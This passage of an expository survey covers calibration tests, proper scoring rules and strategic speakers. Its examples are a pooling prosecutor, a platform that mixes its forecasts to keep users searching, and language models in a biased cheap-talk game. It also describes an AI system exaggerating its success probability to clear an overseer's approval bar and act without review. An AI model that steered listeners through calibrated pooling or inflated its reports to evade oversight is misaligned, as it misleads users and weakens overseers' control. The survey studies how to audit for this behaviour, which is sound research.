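Hartline and colleagues left open whether a measure could perfectly reward honesty when the speaker learns each outcome before the next report. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no such measure can both approach zero for calibrated speakers and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones. They mention that Dewasurendra independently proved related results.

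Their introductory example has n fair coin tosses followed by n events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 2ⁿ chance that every toss comes up tails, which would make an honest speaker's 50% reports for heads look badly wrong. If the speaker then kept reporting 50% for the certain events, half of all its 50% reports would come true and its record would look perfect. A speaker can therefore lower its expected error by planning to be honest unless every toss comes up tails. The example assumes that the measure ignores the order of events, but the full proof doesn't need this assumption.

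With 50 tosses, the speaker would get this opportunity about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Gokul and colleagues prove that some incentive to misreport always remains and can shrink no faster than exponentially as the record grows. They also build measures that come very close to this limit. They take an ordinary calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance and count anything below zero as zero. They then add a small multiple of the Brier score, which gives every speaker an unavoidable loss when events are uncertain. Anything a strategic speaker could save is tiny compared with this loss. The ratio of the honest speaker's expected error to the lowest possible expected error therefore approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows.

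For most purposes this is as good as rewarding honesty perfectly. But it concerns what a speaker that wants a low error has reason to do. An assessor who finds a good record still has to decide what that record is evidence of.

### Reading a calibration record beside a score

A long, well-calibrated record is good evidence that listeners with no other information could have taken the reports at face value. It is weak evidence about belief, because ignorance, repairs and pooling can all produce the same record. (Pooling can also serve to influence a listener, which an assessor may care about for other reasons.)

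An assessor can use the order of the reports to look for repairs. An honest speaker who knows the probabilities should be calibrated on any set of days chosen using only what had happened beforehand. The assessor could collect the days on which the speaker reported 50% after its earlier 50% reports had come true too often. If rain fell on about 20% of those days, the speaker was probably using them to correct its record. In Haghtalab and colleagues' blocks, a 50% report that directly follows heads never comes true. This check would not expose an ignorant speaker who planned for it. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a speaker can satisfy a list of such checks at once by randomising its reports.

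A record of proper scores is much better evidence of knowledge than calibration is. A speaker that knows only that it rains on half of all days cannot expect a Brier score below 0.25, however it randomises, while the honest speaker in the weather example can expect 0.16. Over 100 independent cases, the standard error of the honest speaker's average is 0.024, so the gap of 0.09 is nearly four standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. Where nothing is predictable, though, a knowledgeable speaker cannot expect to score better than an ignorant one, so the assessor cannot judge a speaker's competence from a score of 0.25.

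A speaker can forecast well using someone else's knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) study how to beat another forecaster using that forecaster's reports. One simple method is to replace each report with how often it has rained after that same report so far. If the original forecaster is overconfident, someone using this method will eventually get a better Brier score without knowing anything about the weather.

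An assessor also can't tell from the score what a speaker held back. A speaker who always knows tomorrow's weather for certain could group its days so that its reports of 80% and 20% were calibrated, and it would get the same 0.16 as the honest speaker. The Brier score gives the speaker a reason to disclose more, since reporting everything it knew would have reduced its loss to zero. But this incentive reassures an assessor only if the assessor knows that the speaker wanted a good score.

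## Can a calibrated speaker steer its listener by being less precise?

A speaker that gains from what its listener does can steer the listener by giving different cases the same report, and its reports can still match the observed frequencies. The best-known example, about a prosecutor and a judge, comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked how far someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what that listener learns.

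### The prosecutor and the judge

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor learns whether each defendant is guilty and reports a probability of guilt, and the judge convicts whenever the report is at least 50%. An honest prosecutor reports 100% for the 30 guilty defendants and 0% for the other 70, so the judge convicts 30 people.

A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible can get 60, twice the number of guilty defendants. She reports 50% for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones chosen at random, and 0% for the remaining 40. Her reports are perfectly calibrated, because half of the defendants she reports at 50% are guilty and none of those she reports at 0% are. The judge convicts everyone reported at 50% or above. No calibrated prosecutor can get more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people she reports at 50% or above must be guilty,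 and there are only 30 guilty defendants.

The judge gains nothing from these reports, because trusting the prosecutor leads to 30 wrong verdicts, the same number as acquitting everyone. The guarantee that a listener won't regret trusting calibrated reports still holds, since acquitting everyone with a 50% report would have been no better than convicting them. If the judge acquits when the odds are exactly even, the prosecutor can report 51% instead and still get nearly 59 convictions.

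In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor commits in advance to a rule for what she will disclose, and the judge knows the rule. Without that commitment, she would report 50% for every defendant, because even after learning that one was innocent she would rather report 50% than 0%. The judge would realize this and acquit them all, since only 30% are guilty. A calibration test can replace the commitment, provided the truth about each defendant eventually comes out. If the prosecutor reports 50% for everyone, she fails the test with a calibration error of 0.2.

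### What a calibration test permits

In work first presented in 2024, Jain and Perchet prove that this works in many settings besides the courtroom. Their speaker knows the true probability of each day's event. The listener follows the reports as long as the speaker's record passes a calibration test, whose margin of error shrinks towards zero over time. Whenever the record fails, the listener ignores the report and the speaker incurs a penalty. The proof assumes that the true probability takes only finitely many values and that the process behind the events is stationary and ergodic. Roughly, this means that the odds follow the same pattern throughout and that the pattern can be learned from any long sequence of events.

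Under these conditions, the long-run patterns of reports that pass the test are the mean-preserving contractions of the honest reports. To construct one, the speaker divides the cases with each true probability among several pools, in fixed proportions, and reports the average probability in each pool. Suppose a share wᵢ of all cases has true probability pᵢ, and the speaker puts a fraction gᵢⱼ of these into pool j. The pool then contains a share

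vⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢgᵢⱼ

of all cases, and its report fⱼ has to satisfy

vⱼfⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢgᵢⱼ.

The prosecutor reports a 50% chance of guilt for all of the guilty defendants and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. This group makes up 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all cases. Guilty defendants make up 0.3 of all cases, so the fraction of the group that is guilty is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, which matches the report.

A contraction moves reports towards the middle without changing their average. The speaker therefore cannot regularly give reports more extreme than its most extreme honest ones, and its average report must equal the base rate. If there are only two honest reports, any pattern of reports that meets these two conditions will pass the calibration test. With more than two, what the speaker knows also limits its reports. Suppose the honest report is 50% on eight days in ten, 0% on one and 100% on one. Reporting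 0% on half of the days and 100% on the other half would meet both conditions but fail the test, because the speaker cannot tell on which of the 50% days the event will happen.

Only contractions pass because each report must equal the average true probability on the days it is used. In the long run, calibration makes the report match the frequency of the event on those days. That frequency also approaches the average true probability, because the speaker chooses its report before seeing the outcome and so cannot pick days on which it will be lucky. A speaker might use a slightly different number every day, so Jain and Perchet first group reports into narrow ranges and then let the ranges shrink.

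The converse is easier to prove. Each day the speaker draws its report at random, given the true probability, in the proportions the contraction requires. Since the true probabilities recur in stable proportions, the days with the same report come to contain the right mixture of true probabilities, and the frequency of the event on those days approaches the report. Bad luck can still make the speaker fail the test in the short run, so Jain and Perchet require the margin of error to shrink slowly enough that such failures take up a share of days that approaches zero.

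So the most a speaker who always passes can earn on average is what the best contraction gives it. Economists call this amount the persuasion value, and it is what Kamenica and Gentzkow's speaker earns with the power to commit.

Jain and Perchet prove that a speaker who sometimes fails the test gains at most in proportion to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty for each failure removes the incentive to fail. For example, the prosecutor could report 50% for guilty defendants only while the judge is ignoring her, then use this surplus to cover extra innocent defendants once the judge is listening again. But each guilty defendant in the surplus covers only one more innocent defendant.

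Suppose a speaker has two honest reports, and a graph shows its payoff for each report from the lower honest value to the higher one. If a string is stretched tightly over the top of the curve, its height at the base rate is the persuasion value, and the best reports to use are where it touches the curve on either side of the base rate. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there on, so the string rises from 0 at a report of 0% to 1 at a report of 50%. At the base rate of 30%, its height is 0.6. If the payoff curve bends upwards throughout, the string touches it only at the two ends and the speaker does best by being honest, so an outside stake does not always lead to pooling.

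A speaker needs some knowledge to steer its listener this way. A prosecutor who could not tell the guilty from the innocent could stay calibrated by reporting 30% for everyone, but she would win no convictions. The speaker does not need to know the exact probabilities, though. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from past data which predictions serve the speaker best while keeping them decision calibrated for its listeners. With one listener, the speaker does about as well as one that knows the full distribution and chooses from the same predictors. The amount of data needed does not depend on how many different situations can arise. The speaker's aims may be benign, as in their example of a government whose forecasts of growing conditions encourage farmers to plant a wider range of crops.

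### A platform that gains from vagueness

Jain and Perchet apply their theorem to a financial platform that forecasts each day whether the market will be in a high or a low state. The state stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.95, so an honest platform reports a 5% chance of a high state on half of the days and a 95% chance on the other half.

The platform has two aims. It wants users to spend time on its site, and a user who reads a vague forecast keeps looking for information until they are 95% sure either way. It also wants a reputation for precision. For a report f between 5% and 95%, its payoff is

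κ₁[ℓ(0.95) − ℓ(f)] + κ₂(f − 0.5)², where ℓ(f) = (2f − 1) ln(f/(1 − f)).

The first term is the value of the user's time and the second is the value of the reputation. If κ₁ is 1 and κ₂ is about 12.8, the best calibrated reports are 15% and 85%.

| Reports | Value of users' time | Value of reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 5% / 95% | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Pooled, 15% / 85% | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
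| Always 50% | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |

To stay calibrated, the platform must mix its reports rather than always replace 5% with 15%. When the true probability is 5%, it reports 15% eight times in nine and 85% once in nine. When the true probability is 95%, it does the reverse. Over 1,800 days, split evenly between the two probabilities, it reports 15% on about 800 of the 5% days and 100 of the 95% days. The market is high on about 40 + 95 = 135 of these 900 days, which is 15%.

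"Less precise" therefore understates what the platform does. On one day in nine, it reports a probability 80 percentage points away from what it believes and on the wrong side of 50%. A user who invests whenever the report is above 50% would choose wrongly on 5% of days if the platform were honest. With the pooled reports, the user chooses wrongly on 15% of days and would find nothing amiss in their records.

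### Why a heavier penalty does not force disclosure

In some economic models of lying, a severe enough penalty for misreporting makes the speaker reveal everything. The speaker in those models can only name a state of the world, such as "guilty" or "innocent", so it can avoid the penalty only by naming the right one. Guo and Shmaya instead let the speaker state probabilities, and penalise the gap between each stated probability and the true frequency behind it. A speaker can then avoid the penalty without revealing everything, because a vague report can be perfectly accurate.

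In this model, the listener sees each report but not the rule that produced it. The speaker's penalty is the average gap times a weight λ. The prosecutor's usual plan is to report 50% in 60% of cases. If she also reports 50% for a further share ε of defendants, all innocent, her average gap becomes 0.5 × (0.6 + ε) − 0.3 = ε/2, so her penalty is λε/2. She gains ε times the probability that the judge convicts after a 50% report, so she is deterred only if that probability is at most λ/2. With λ = 1, the judge can convict after at most half of the 50% reports, and is willing to do so, being indifferent between the two verdicts at 50%. Once λ reaches 2, the judge can convict after every 50% report, and the prosecutor gets her full 60 convictions.

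The heavier penalty thus makes the speaker more credible, but in this example only the speaker benefits: the prosecutor wins more convictions as λ rises, while the judge does no better than by acquitting everyone. Guo and Shmaya prove that, in almost all games of this kind, a high enough penalty lets the speaker get as close as it likes to the payoff it could get by committing to a rule in advance.

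Other equilibria remain, including one in which the speaker always reports the base rate and the listener ignores every report. Guo and Shmaya use a second argument to rule these out when the penalty grows at least in proportion to the gap. If λ is high, the speaker does worse by being miscalibrated than by being calibrated, whatever the listener does, so a rational speaker will be calibrated. A listener who understands this will believe every report, even an unexpected one. The speaker will then choose whichever calibrated reports serve it best.

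The shape of the penalty also matters, because some measures of the gap, such as the Kullback–Leibler distance (which underlies the logarithmic score), penalize small misstatements very little. A prosecutor facing such a penalty would always be tempted to exaggerate the 50% report a little more, so the judge could not trust it. In Guo and Shmaya's solution, she exaggerates enough that going further would add a lot to her penalty. With λ = 2, she reports about 70% for a group in which half are guilty. The judge expects the exaggeration and reads 70% as 50%. They note that Redfin's "hot home" label exaggerates in the same direction, with a stated rate of 70% and an actual rate of 53%. A speaker that exaggerates as the prosecutor does would fail a calibration audit even though its listener was not fooled.

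### What a small permitted error buys

Real tests have to tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* studies how much a speaker can gain from a fixed allowance for error when the listener keeps trusting the reports. If the prosecutor reports 50% for a share z of defendants that includes all the guilty ones, her calibration error is 0.5z − 0.3, so an allowance of ε lets her raise z to 0.6 + 2ε. With an allowance of 0.05 she gets 70 convictions per 100 defendants, and with 0.2 she can convict everyone.

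With the allowance of 0.05, the judge wrongly convicts 40 people. Without any reports, the judge would have acquitted everyone and reached only 30 wrong verdicts. The extra loss of 0.1 per defendant is exactly twice the calibration error, which is the upper limit on a trusting listener's extra loss.

The paper proves that a speaker whose payoff depends only on the report and the action it leads to does best by using the allowance to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones, while keeping the reports in between calibrated. One of these two distortions may be absent, as with the prosecutor, who cannot go below 0%. This is the reverse of pooling, which moves reports towards the middle, and a speaker can combine the two. A larger allowance doesn't always hurt the listener. In one of the paper's examples, the listener does better when the speaker may be slightly miscalibrated than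 when it must be perfectly calibrated.

Researchers often see overconfidence at both extremes in neural networks, and the paper suggests that its theorem may explain this if the network's training loss is treated as the speaker's payoff. A persuasive speaker would exaggerate its reports at the extremes, but ordinary training also produces such reports, so an auditor can't infer persuasion from them alone.

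### Listeners who learn from experience

A listener could ignore the literal meaning of each report and learn which action has worked best after it. Jain and Perchet show that this can make the listener easier to steer. They use a process in which the true probability is 20% or 80%, and a game in which a speaker who must pass a calibration test can earn at most 2 a day on average.

For the first half of the game, the speaker says "low" when the probability is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, and then it swaps the two words. The listener goes by the whole record, in which "low" still looks like a sign that the event is unlikely. During the second half, the frequency of the event after "low" rises from 20% towards 50%. It passes 25% after about one-eleventh of the second half, and the listener then responds to "low" with an action that suits a probability between 25% and 50%. The probability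 on those days is really 80%, and the speaker earns 3.2 a day from the mismatch. Its average over the whole game is 28/11, or about 2.55.

A calibration test would have prevented this. If "low" had been a report of 20%, the event would have followed it half the time by the end of the game, an error of 30 percentage points. Calibration lets the speaker pool, but it stops the speaker from changing what its reports mean once the listener has learned to rely on them.

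### What pooling costs under a proper score

The natural reply is to score the speaker's reports instead of testing their calibration, since a strictly proper score penalises pooling. In the platform example, honest reports have an expected Brier loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the pooled reports have one of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Most of the increase of 0.08 comes from the one day in nine on which the report is 80 points from the platform's belief. The platform incurs this extra loss even if nobody discovers the pooling.

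The platform will stop pooling only if it loses more from pooling than it gains, and some concern for accuracy may not be enough to make it stop. A calibrated report f has an expected Brier loss of f(1 − f), which equals 0.25 − (f − 0.5)². The reputation term in the platform's payoff, κ₂(f − 0.5)², therefore has the same effect on a calibrated platform as a reward for a good Brier score. Even with this incentive, the platform prefers to report 15% and 85%. Its best reports become more precise as κ₂ rises, but they reach the honest 5% and 95% only when κ₂ is about 27.6, more than twice its value in the example.

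The prosecutor's honest reports have a Brier loss of zero, and her pooled reports average 0.15. Per 100 defendants, pooling gains her 30 convictions and adds 15 points of Brier loss, so she will pool if a conviction is worth more than half a point to her. A Brier payment would stop a prosecutor from pooling if she cared only slightly about convictions, but not if her career depended on them.

### Language models as biased advisers

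In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues tested whether language models become vague when their interests differ from a listener's. They used Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, which is communication that is free and that the listener cannot verify. The speaker sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends one message. The listener then picks a number and wants it to match the true number, while the speaker wants the listener's pick to exceed the true number by a bias b.

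Crawford and Sobel showed that a rational listener would discount any precise claim, so at best the speaker can credibly say which of a few intervals contains the number. Each interval is longer than the one before by four times the speaker's bias. With a bias of 0.01 there can be up to seven intervals, but with a bias of 0.12 there can be only two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

The researchers gave this task to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2025 or earlier. They used five levels of bias and three versions of the instructions: one neutral, one telling the model to maximise its payoff, and one stressing honesty. They tested every combination of model, bias and instructions on the same 200 numbers, for 12,000 messages in all. The main measure is the share of the information about the true number that a listener could recover from the message,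 from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last column gives the intercept of a straight line fitted to the models' reports.

| Bias | Information, models | Information, theory's maximum | Upward shift in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.130 |

The models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the theory allows. They mostly reported the true number plus their bias, rather than an interval. They conveyed almost the same amount of information whether the instructions stressed honesty or told them to maximise their payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe the extra information as evidence of excess truthfulness. But a model that sees 0.50 and reports about 0.62 is informative without being honest. If the listener takes the report at face value, the speaker gets exactly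 the result it wants. The fitted lines combine the three versions of the instructions, so they don't show whether stressing honesty made the models exaggerate less.

Two checks affect how far the results can be trusted. The researchers asked each model which numbers the speaker and the listener would prefer. Claude answered all 15 questions correctly, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 10 and Llama only one, so Llama may have been repeating the number without following the game. The measure of information also depends on how the simulated listener reads the messages. Reading the stated number directly gives an average of 0.70 across the four biases, compared with 0.32 for the theory. Methods that treat the message as ordinary text cannot read its value, and they give 0.30 or less.

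The benchmark provides little evidence about pooling under a calibration test, because the models had no record to protect and nothing to gain from vagueness. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a biased speaker is vague only because the listener would not believe anything more precise, and the vagueness hurts the speaker as well. With a bias of 0.12, the speaker's expected loss is 0.050 with the two intervals and 0.014 if it reveals the number. A calibration test would change these incentives because it would detect a constant upward shift. A model that wanted to keep influencing its listener would then need a strategy that passes, such as pooling. To test for that, researchers would need to run the experiment over many rounds, with reports given as probabilities and a listener who ignores the model once its record fails the test.

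### Signs of pooling in a deployed system

Since pooled reports pass a calibration check, an auditor would have to show that the system had information its reports left out. One way is to ask for the same probabilities in a neutral setting, as MASK does for facts. The weather speaker, for example, knows the chance of rain is 80% or 20% but reports 60% or 40%. Out of 30 days with a 60% report, it would have believed 80% on about 20 and 20% on about 10. If its neutral answers showed which days were which, the auditor would find rain on about 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. That gap is nearly four standard errors, even with so few days.

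If the system gives the same vague answer in both settings, its actions could still reveal that it knows more than it says. For example, if the financial platform also traded with its own money, its trades on days when it reported 85% would show which of those days it expected a low market. Yamin and colleagues found that models' medical decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities. This is evidence of the same general kind, but their set-up gave the models no reason to steer anyone.

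Missing information alone would not show that a system was steering its listeners, because the system may round its numbers or its training may have pulled them towards the middle. An auditor could separate these causes from persuasion by changing what the system stands to gain and checking whether its reports change too. If the judge began to require a 60% probability of guilt instead of 50%, a prosecutor who pooled defendants to win convictions would move her reports to 60% and include fewer innocent defendants, and her convictions would fall from 60 to 50. A prosecutor who was merely vague would have no reason to change her reports. An auditor could run the same experiment on an AI shopping assistant by varying how confident a simulated customer must be before buying and checking whether the assistant's reports cluster just above that level each time.

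## Does a proper score keep a speaker honest that has other things to gain?

The proof that a strictly proper score rewards honesty assumes that the speaker cares only about the score and that the report does not affect the event. Both assumptions can fail when somebody acts on the report, because the speaker may care what that person decides and the decision may affect the event.

### A stake in the decision

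In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studies an expert who receives a proper score and also benefits from the decision that the forecast leads to. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 50%, and the forecaster then gets a kickback worth 0.04 in the units of her Brier score. If she believes the chance of rain is 35%, reporting 50% worsens her expected score by 0.0225 but earns her the kickback, so she misreports. If she believes it is 20%, the same report worsens her expected score by 0.09, so she is honest. She is also honest when she believes it is above 50%, because the mayor rents the hall anyway. The kickback therefore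 distorts her report only when her belief is between 30% and 50%. The width of that band is the square root of the kickback in Brier units, so the mayor would have to pay four times as much for accuracy to halve the width.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from the forecaster's payment whatever she gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts 0.04 each time she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and only the Brier score influences the report. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can later verify the decision.

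The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If she deducts only 0.03, the remaining 0.01 still leads a forecaster whose belief is between 40% and 50% to misreport it. Boutilier derives general bounds on this kind of error. The mayor's loss is limited too, because the misreports occur near the threshold where she is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. A forecaster who expects a deduction may also refuse to forecast, especially if she thinks the mayor will rent the hall anyway. The mayor has to pay more to prevent this.

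### When a confident report earns permission to act

An AI system may have to state how likely an action is to succeed before it can act without human review. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies Boutilier's model to this case. Training rewards the system for accuracy under a proper score, and an overseer uses the same report to decide whether to approve the action. The overseer can only choose which reports to approve. It can't use Boutilier's deduction, because training has already fixed the score and what the system gains by acting is not money that anyone can take back.

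Suppose a successful action is worth 3 to the overseer, a failed one is worth −7, and refusing permission is worth 0. The overseer then wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success. Reporting r when it believes p adds (p − r)² to the speaker's expected Brier penalty, and approval is worth 0.01 to the speaker on the same scale. If the overseer approves every report of 70% or more, a speaker that believes the chance is at least 60% will report at least 70%, because exaggerating by up to ten points adds no more than 0.01 to the penalty. The overseer will therefore approve many actions with negative expected value.

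The overseer should instead set the bar at 80%. A speaker who believes 70% would lose exactly 0.01 in expected score by reporting 80%. Speakers with lower beliefs would lose more, so they do not exaggerate to reach the bar.

| Belief | Cost of reporting 80% | Best report | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0225 | 65% | No |
| 69% | 0.0121 | 69% | No |
| 72% | 0.0064 | 80% | Yes |
| 78% | 0.0004 | 80% | Yes |
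| 90% | 0.0100 | 90% | Yes |

The overseer approves exactly the right actions, but every speaker whose belief is between 70% and 80% reports falsely. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the same method works for every strictly proper score, provided approval is not worth too much. The overseer finds the report at which a speaker at the break-even probability would lose as much expected score by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. For the Brier score, this report is the break-even probability plus the square root of the value of approval. The overseer does not need to know how common each belief is.

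These speakers leave evidence, unlike the calibrated prosecutor who pooled guilty and innocent defendants. If their beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 70% and 80%, only 75% of the actions reported at 80% will succeed. The record will also contain many reports at 80% and none between 70% and 80%. An auditor can tell from this that speakers are exaggerating, but not which of them believed 71% and which believed 79%.

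### Why a better approval rule does not restore honesty

An overseer could make the distortion easy to undo by approving each action with a probability equal to the report. A speaker that believes p and reports r then maximises 0.01r − (p − r)², so it reports p + 0.005, half a percentage point more than it believes. Every speaker exaggerates by this amount, except those whose reports would exceed 100%, so any reader can subtract it. But the overseer would then approve about 30% of the actions with a 30% chance of success, and refuse about 10% of those with a 90% chance.

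To separate good actions from bad ones, the overseer must never approve when the speaker's belief is below 70% and always approve when it is above. A rule under which the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the report can't do this. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best rule never has that form, and that only rules that ignore the report keep all speakers honest. The overseer therefore creates an incentive to exaggerate by using the reports to decide what to approve.

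The overseer could replace the sudden cutoff with a gradual one, approving reports between 70% and 80% with probability (r − 0.7)²/0.01, so that a report of 75% gets approval a quarter of the time. For a speaker who believes 70%, the gain from a higher chance of approval then exactly equals the expected score lost by exaggerating. A speaker with a higher belief loses less by giving the same exaggerated report, so it raises its report all the way to 80%. The decisions and reports are the same as before, except when the speaker believes exactly 70%.

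In this example, the overseer can screen perfectly only if the chance of approval can rise by 20 percentage points for each extra point in the report. A straight line from no approval at 75% to certain approval at 80% is just steep enough. With a line half as steep, from 70% to 80%, a speaker who believes 69% reports 74% and gets approval 40% of the time, while one who believes 71% reports 76% and gets it 60% of the time, so the overseer can no longer separate them cleanly. A small shortfall in steepness does little harm, however. For the standard scores, Lovén and Tarkoma show that the loss under the best available rule grows with the cube of the shortfall when the shortfall is small.

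If approval is worth more than 0.09, no approval threshold is high enough to exclude a speaker who believes 70%, because that speaker gains by reporting 100%. The overseer can respond by approving only reports of 100%, and only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.18, approving such reports half the time reduces its expected value to 0.09 and again excludes every speaker below 70%. The overseer then also loses half of the good actions. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because reporting 100% while believing less carries an infinite expected penalty.

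The exaggeration is harmless if the report is used only for approval, but not if a doctor uses the same number to decide which patient to treat first or an insurer uses it to set a premium. To set the right bar, the overseer must also know how much the system values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is worth 0.0225 instead of 0.01, speakers who believe 65% can gain by reporting 80% to reach the bar. If it is worth only 0.0025, even speakers who believe 74% do not try. Lovén and Tarkoma's model covers a single decision, and they note that the overseer would have to estimate these values from the system's training.

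### Prizes for the top-ranked forecaster

How an organiser uses the scores can give speakers an outside stake. Many forecasting contests add up proper scores but reward only the entrant with the best total. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two entrants. One believes the event is 80% likely and the other reports 90%. If the first entrant reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it happens. Her expected Brier loss rises by 0.0225, but her chance of the prize rises from 20% to 80%.

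Some entrants in real contests choose the forecast most likely to place well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. A developer who trains several AI systems and keeps only the one with the best score runs the same kind of contest.

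Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every misreport. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but an entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two entrants, each one's chance could be one half plus half the amount by which the other's Brier loss exceeds their own. In the example, the first entrant then expects a 50.5% chance of winning from reporting 80%, and 49.4% from reporting 95%.

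However, the less accurate entrant often wins. When there are many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win. This version rewards honesty only if entrants also believe the events are independent.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary contests can fail to make forecasters honest even when there are many events, although organisers often assume otherwise. It also shows that the best forecaster may have reason to be too cautious. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 10% or 90%, while the others know only that half of such events happen.

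Suppose the others always report 50%, which gives them an average Brier loss of 0.25. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 10% or 90% for each event, and the likelier result occurs in a share h of the events, her average loss is 0.01h + 0.81(1 − h). She wins if h is above 70%. If she reports 30% and 70% instead, her average loss is 0.09h + 0.49(1 − h), and she wins if h is above 60%. She gives up some accuracy so that she can still win with worse luck. Monroe and colleagues prove that in this setting there is no equilibrium in which everyone is close to honest, even with arbitrarily many events.

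The misreport is large, but the gain from it can be very small. With 32 events, misreporting cuts the informed forecaster's risk of losing to rivals who report 50% from about 0.08% to less than 0.001%. It also raises her expected Brier loss by 0.04 per event, so even a modest payment for accuracy would make her honest. Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two entrants stay approximately honest. Each must think they have a real chance of winning and be unsure enough about both the outcomes and the other's report.

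### Reports that change the event

A public forecast can change the probability it describes. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call such predictions performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a performative report as honest if it equals the probability the speaker assigns to the event once the report is known. They call such a report a fixed point.

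Suppose that reporting a probability r makes the probability of the event 0.1 + 0.6r. The only fixed point, where the report equals the resulting probability, is 25%, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. As before, the expected Brier loss is the squared error of the report plus the uncertainty of the event, but the speaker now influences both.

| Report | Probability after the report | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
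|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The speaker does best by reporting 0%, although it knows the event will still happen 10% of the time. It loses 0.01 in accuracy by reporting falsely, but the false report makes the event much easier to predict. This speaker would fail a calibration check, because events it calls impossible keep happening. A speaker who always reported 25% would do well on the same check.

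Calibration does not determine which probability a speaker reports when there are several fixed points. In an example about a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use a formula under which reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true at the stated rate. A calibrated speaker could choose any of the three, even though a report of 90% makes a run nine times as likely as a report of 10%. The Brier score does not favour the safer report either, because the honest reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09. A speaker that cares only about its Brier score would instead report that a run is certain, because under the same formula that report raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054.

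### How far the report can move

The convex function G that defines a proper score also determines the size of the distortion. Write f(r) for the probability of the event after report r. The speaker's expected score is

G(r) + (f(r) − r)G′(r).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression is zero there, which gives

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if a small change in the report would not affect the event, or if G is flat at that point, as it is at 50% for the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relation between reports and probabilities is smooth and random enough, the best report is almost never exactly honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

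For the Brier score, G′/G″ is r − ½. The error is therefore at most half the greatest rate at which the report moves the probability. If each extra point in the report moves the event's probability by a tenth of a point, the report can be off by at most five points. In the example above, where the rate is 0.6, the limit is 30 points, but the actual error is 10 because the speaker cannot report less than 0%.

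Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under the Brier score, using 948 randomly generated relations between report and result. The best report differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The difference was below 0.042 in a quarter of the cases and above 0.138 in another quarter. The relations were linear and not based on real forecasts, so these figures show only that substantial errors are possible without a specially chosen example.

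For events with two outcomes, the formula shows that the assessor can reduce the error by choosing a score for which G′/G″ is always small. If G′(r) is e^(Kr), this ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 60, the speaker in the earlier example does best by reporting 27.5%, and the event then happens 26.5% of the time. By increasing K, the assessor can make the error as small as it likes.

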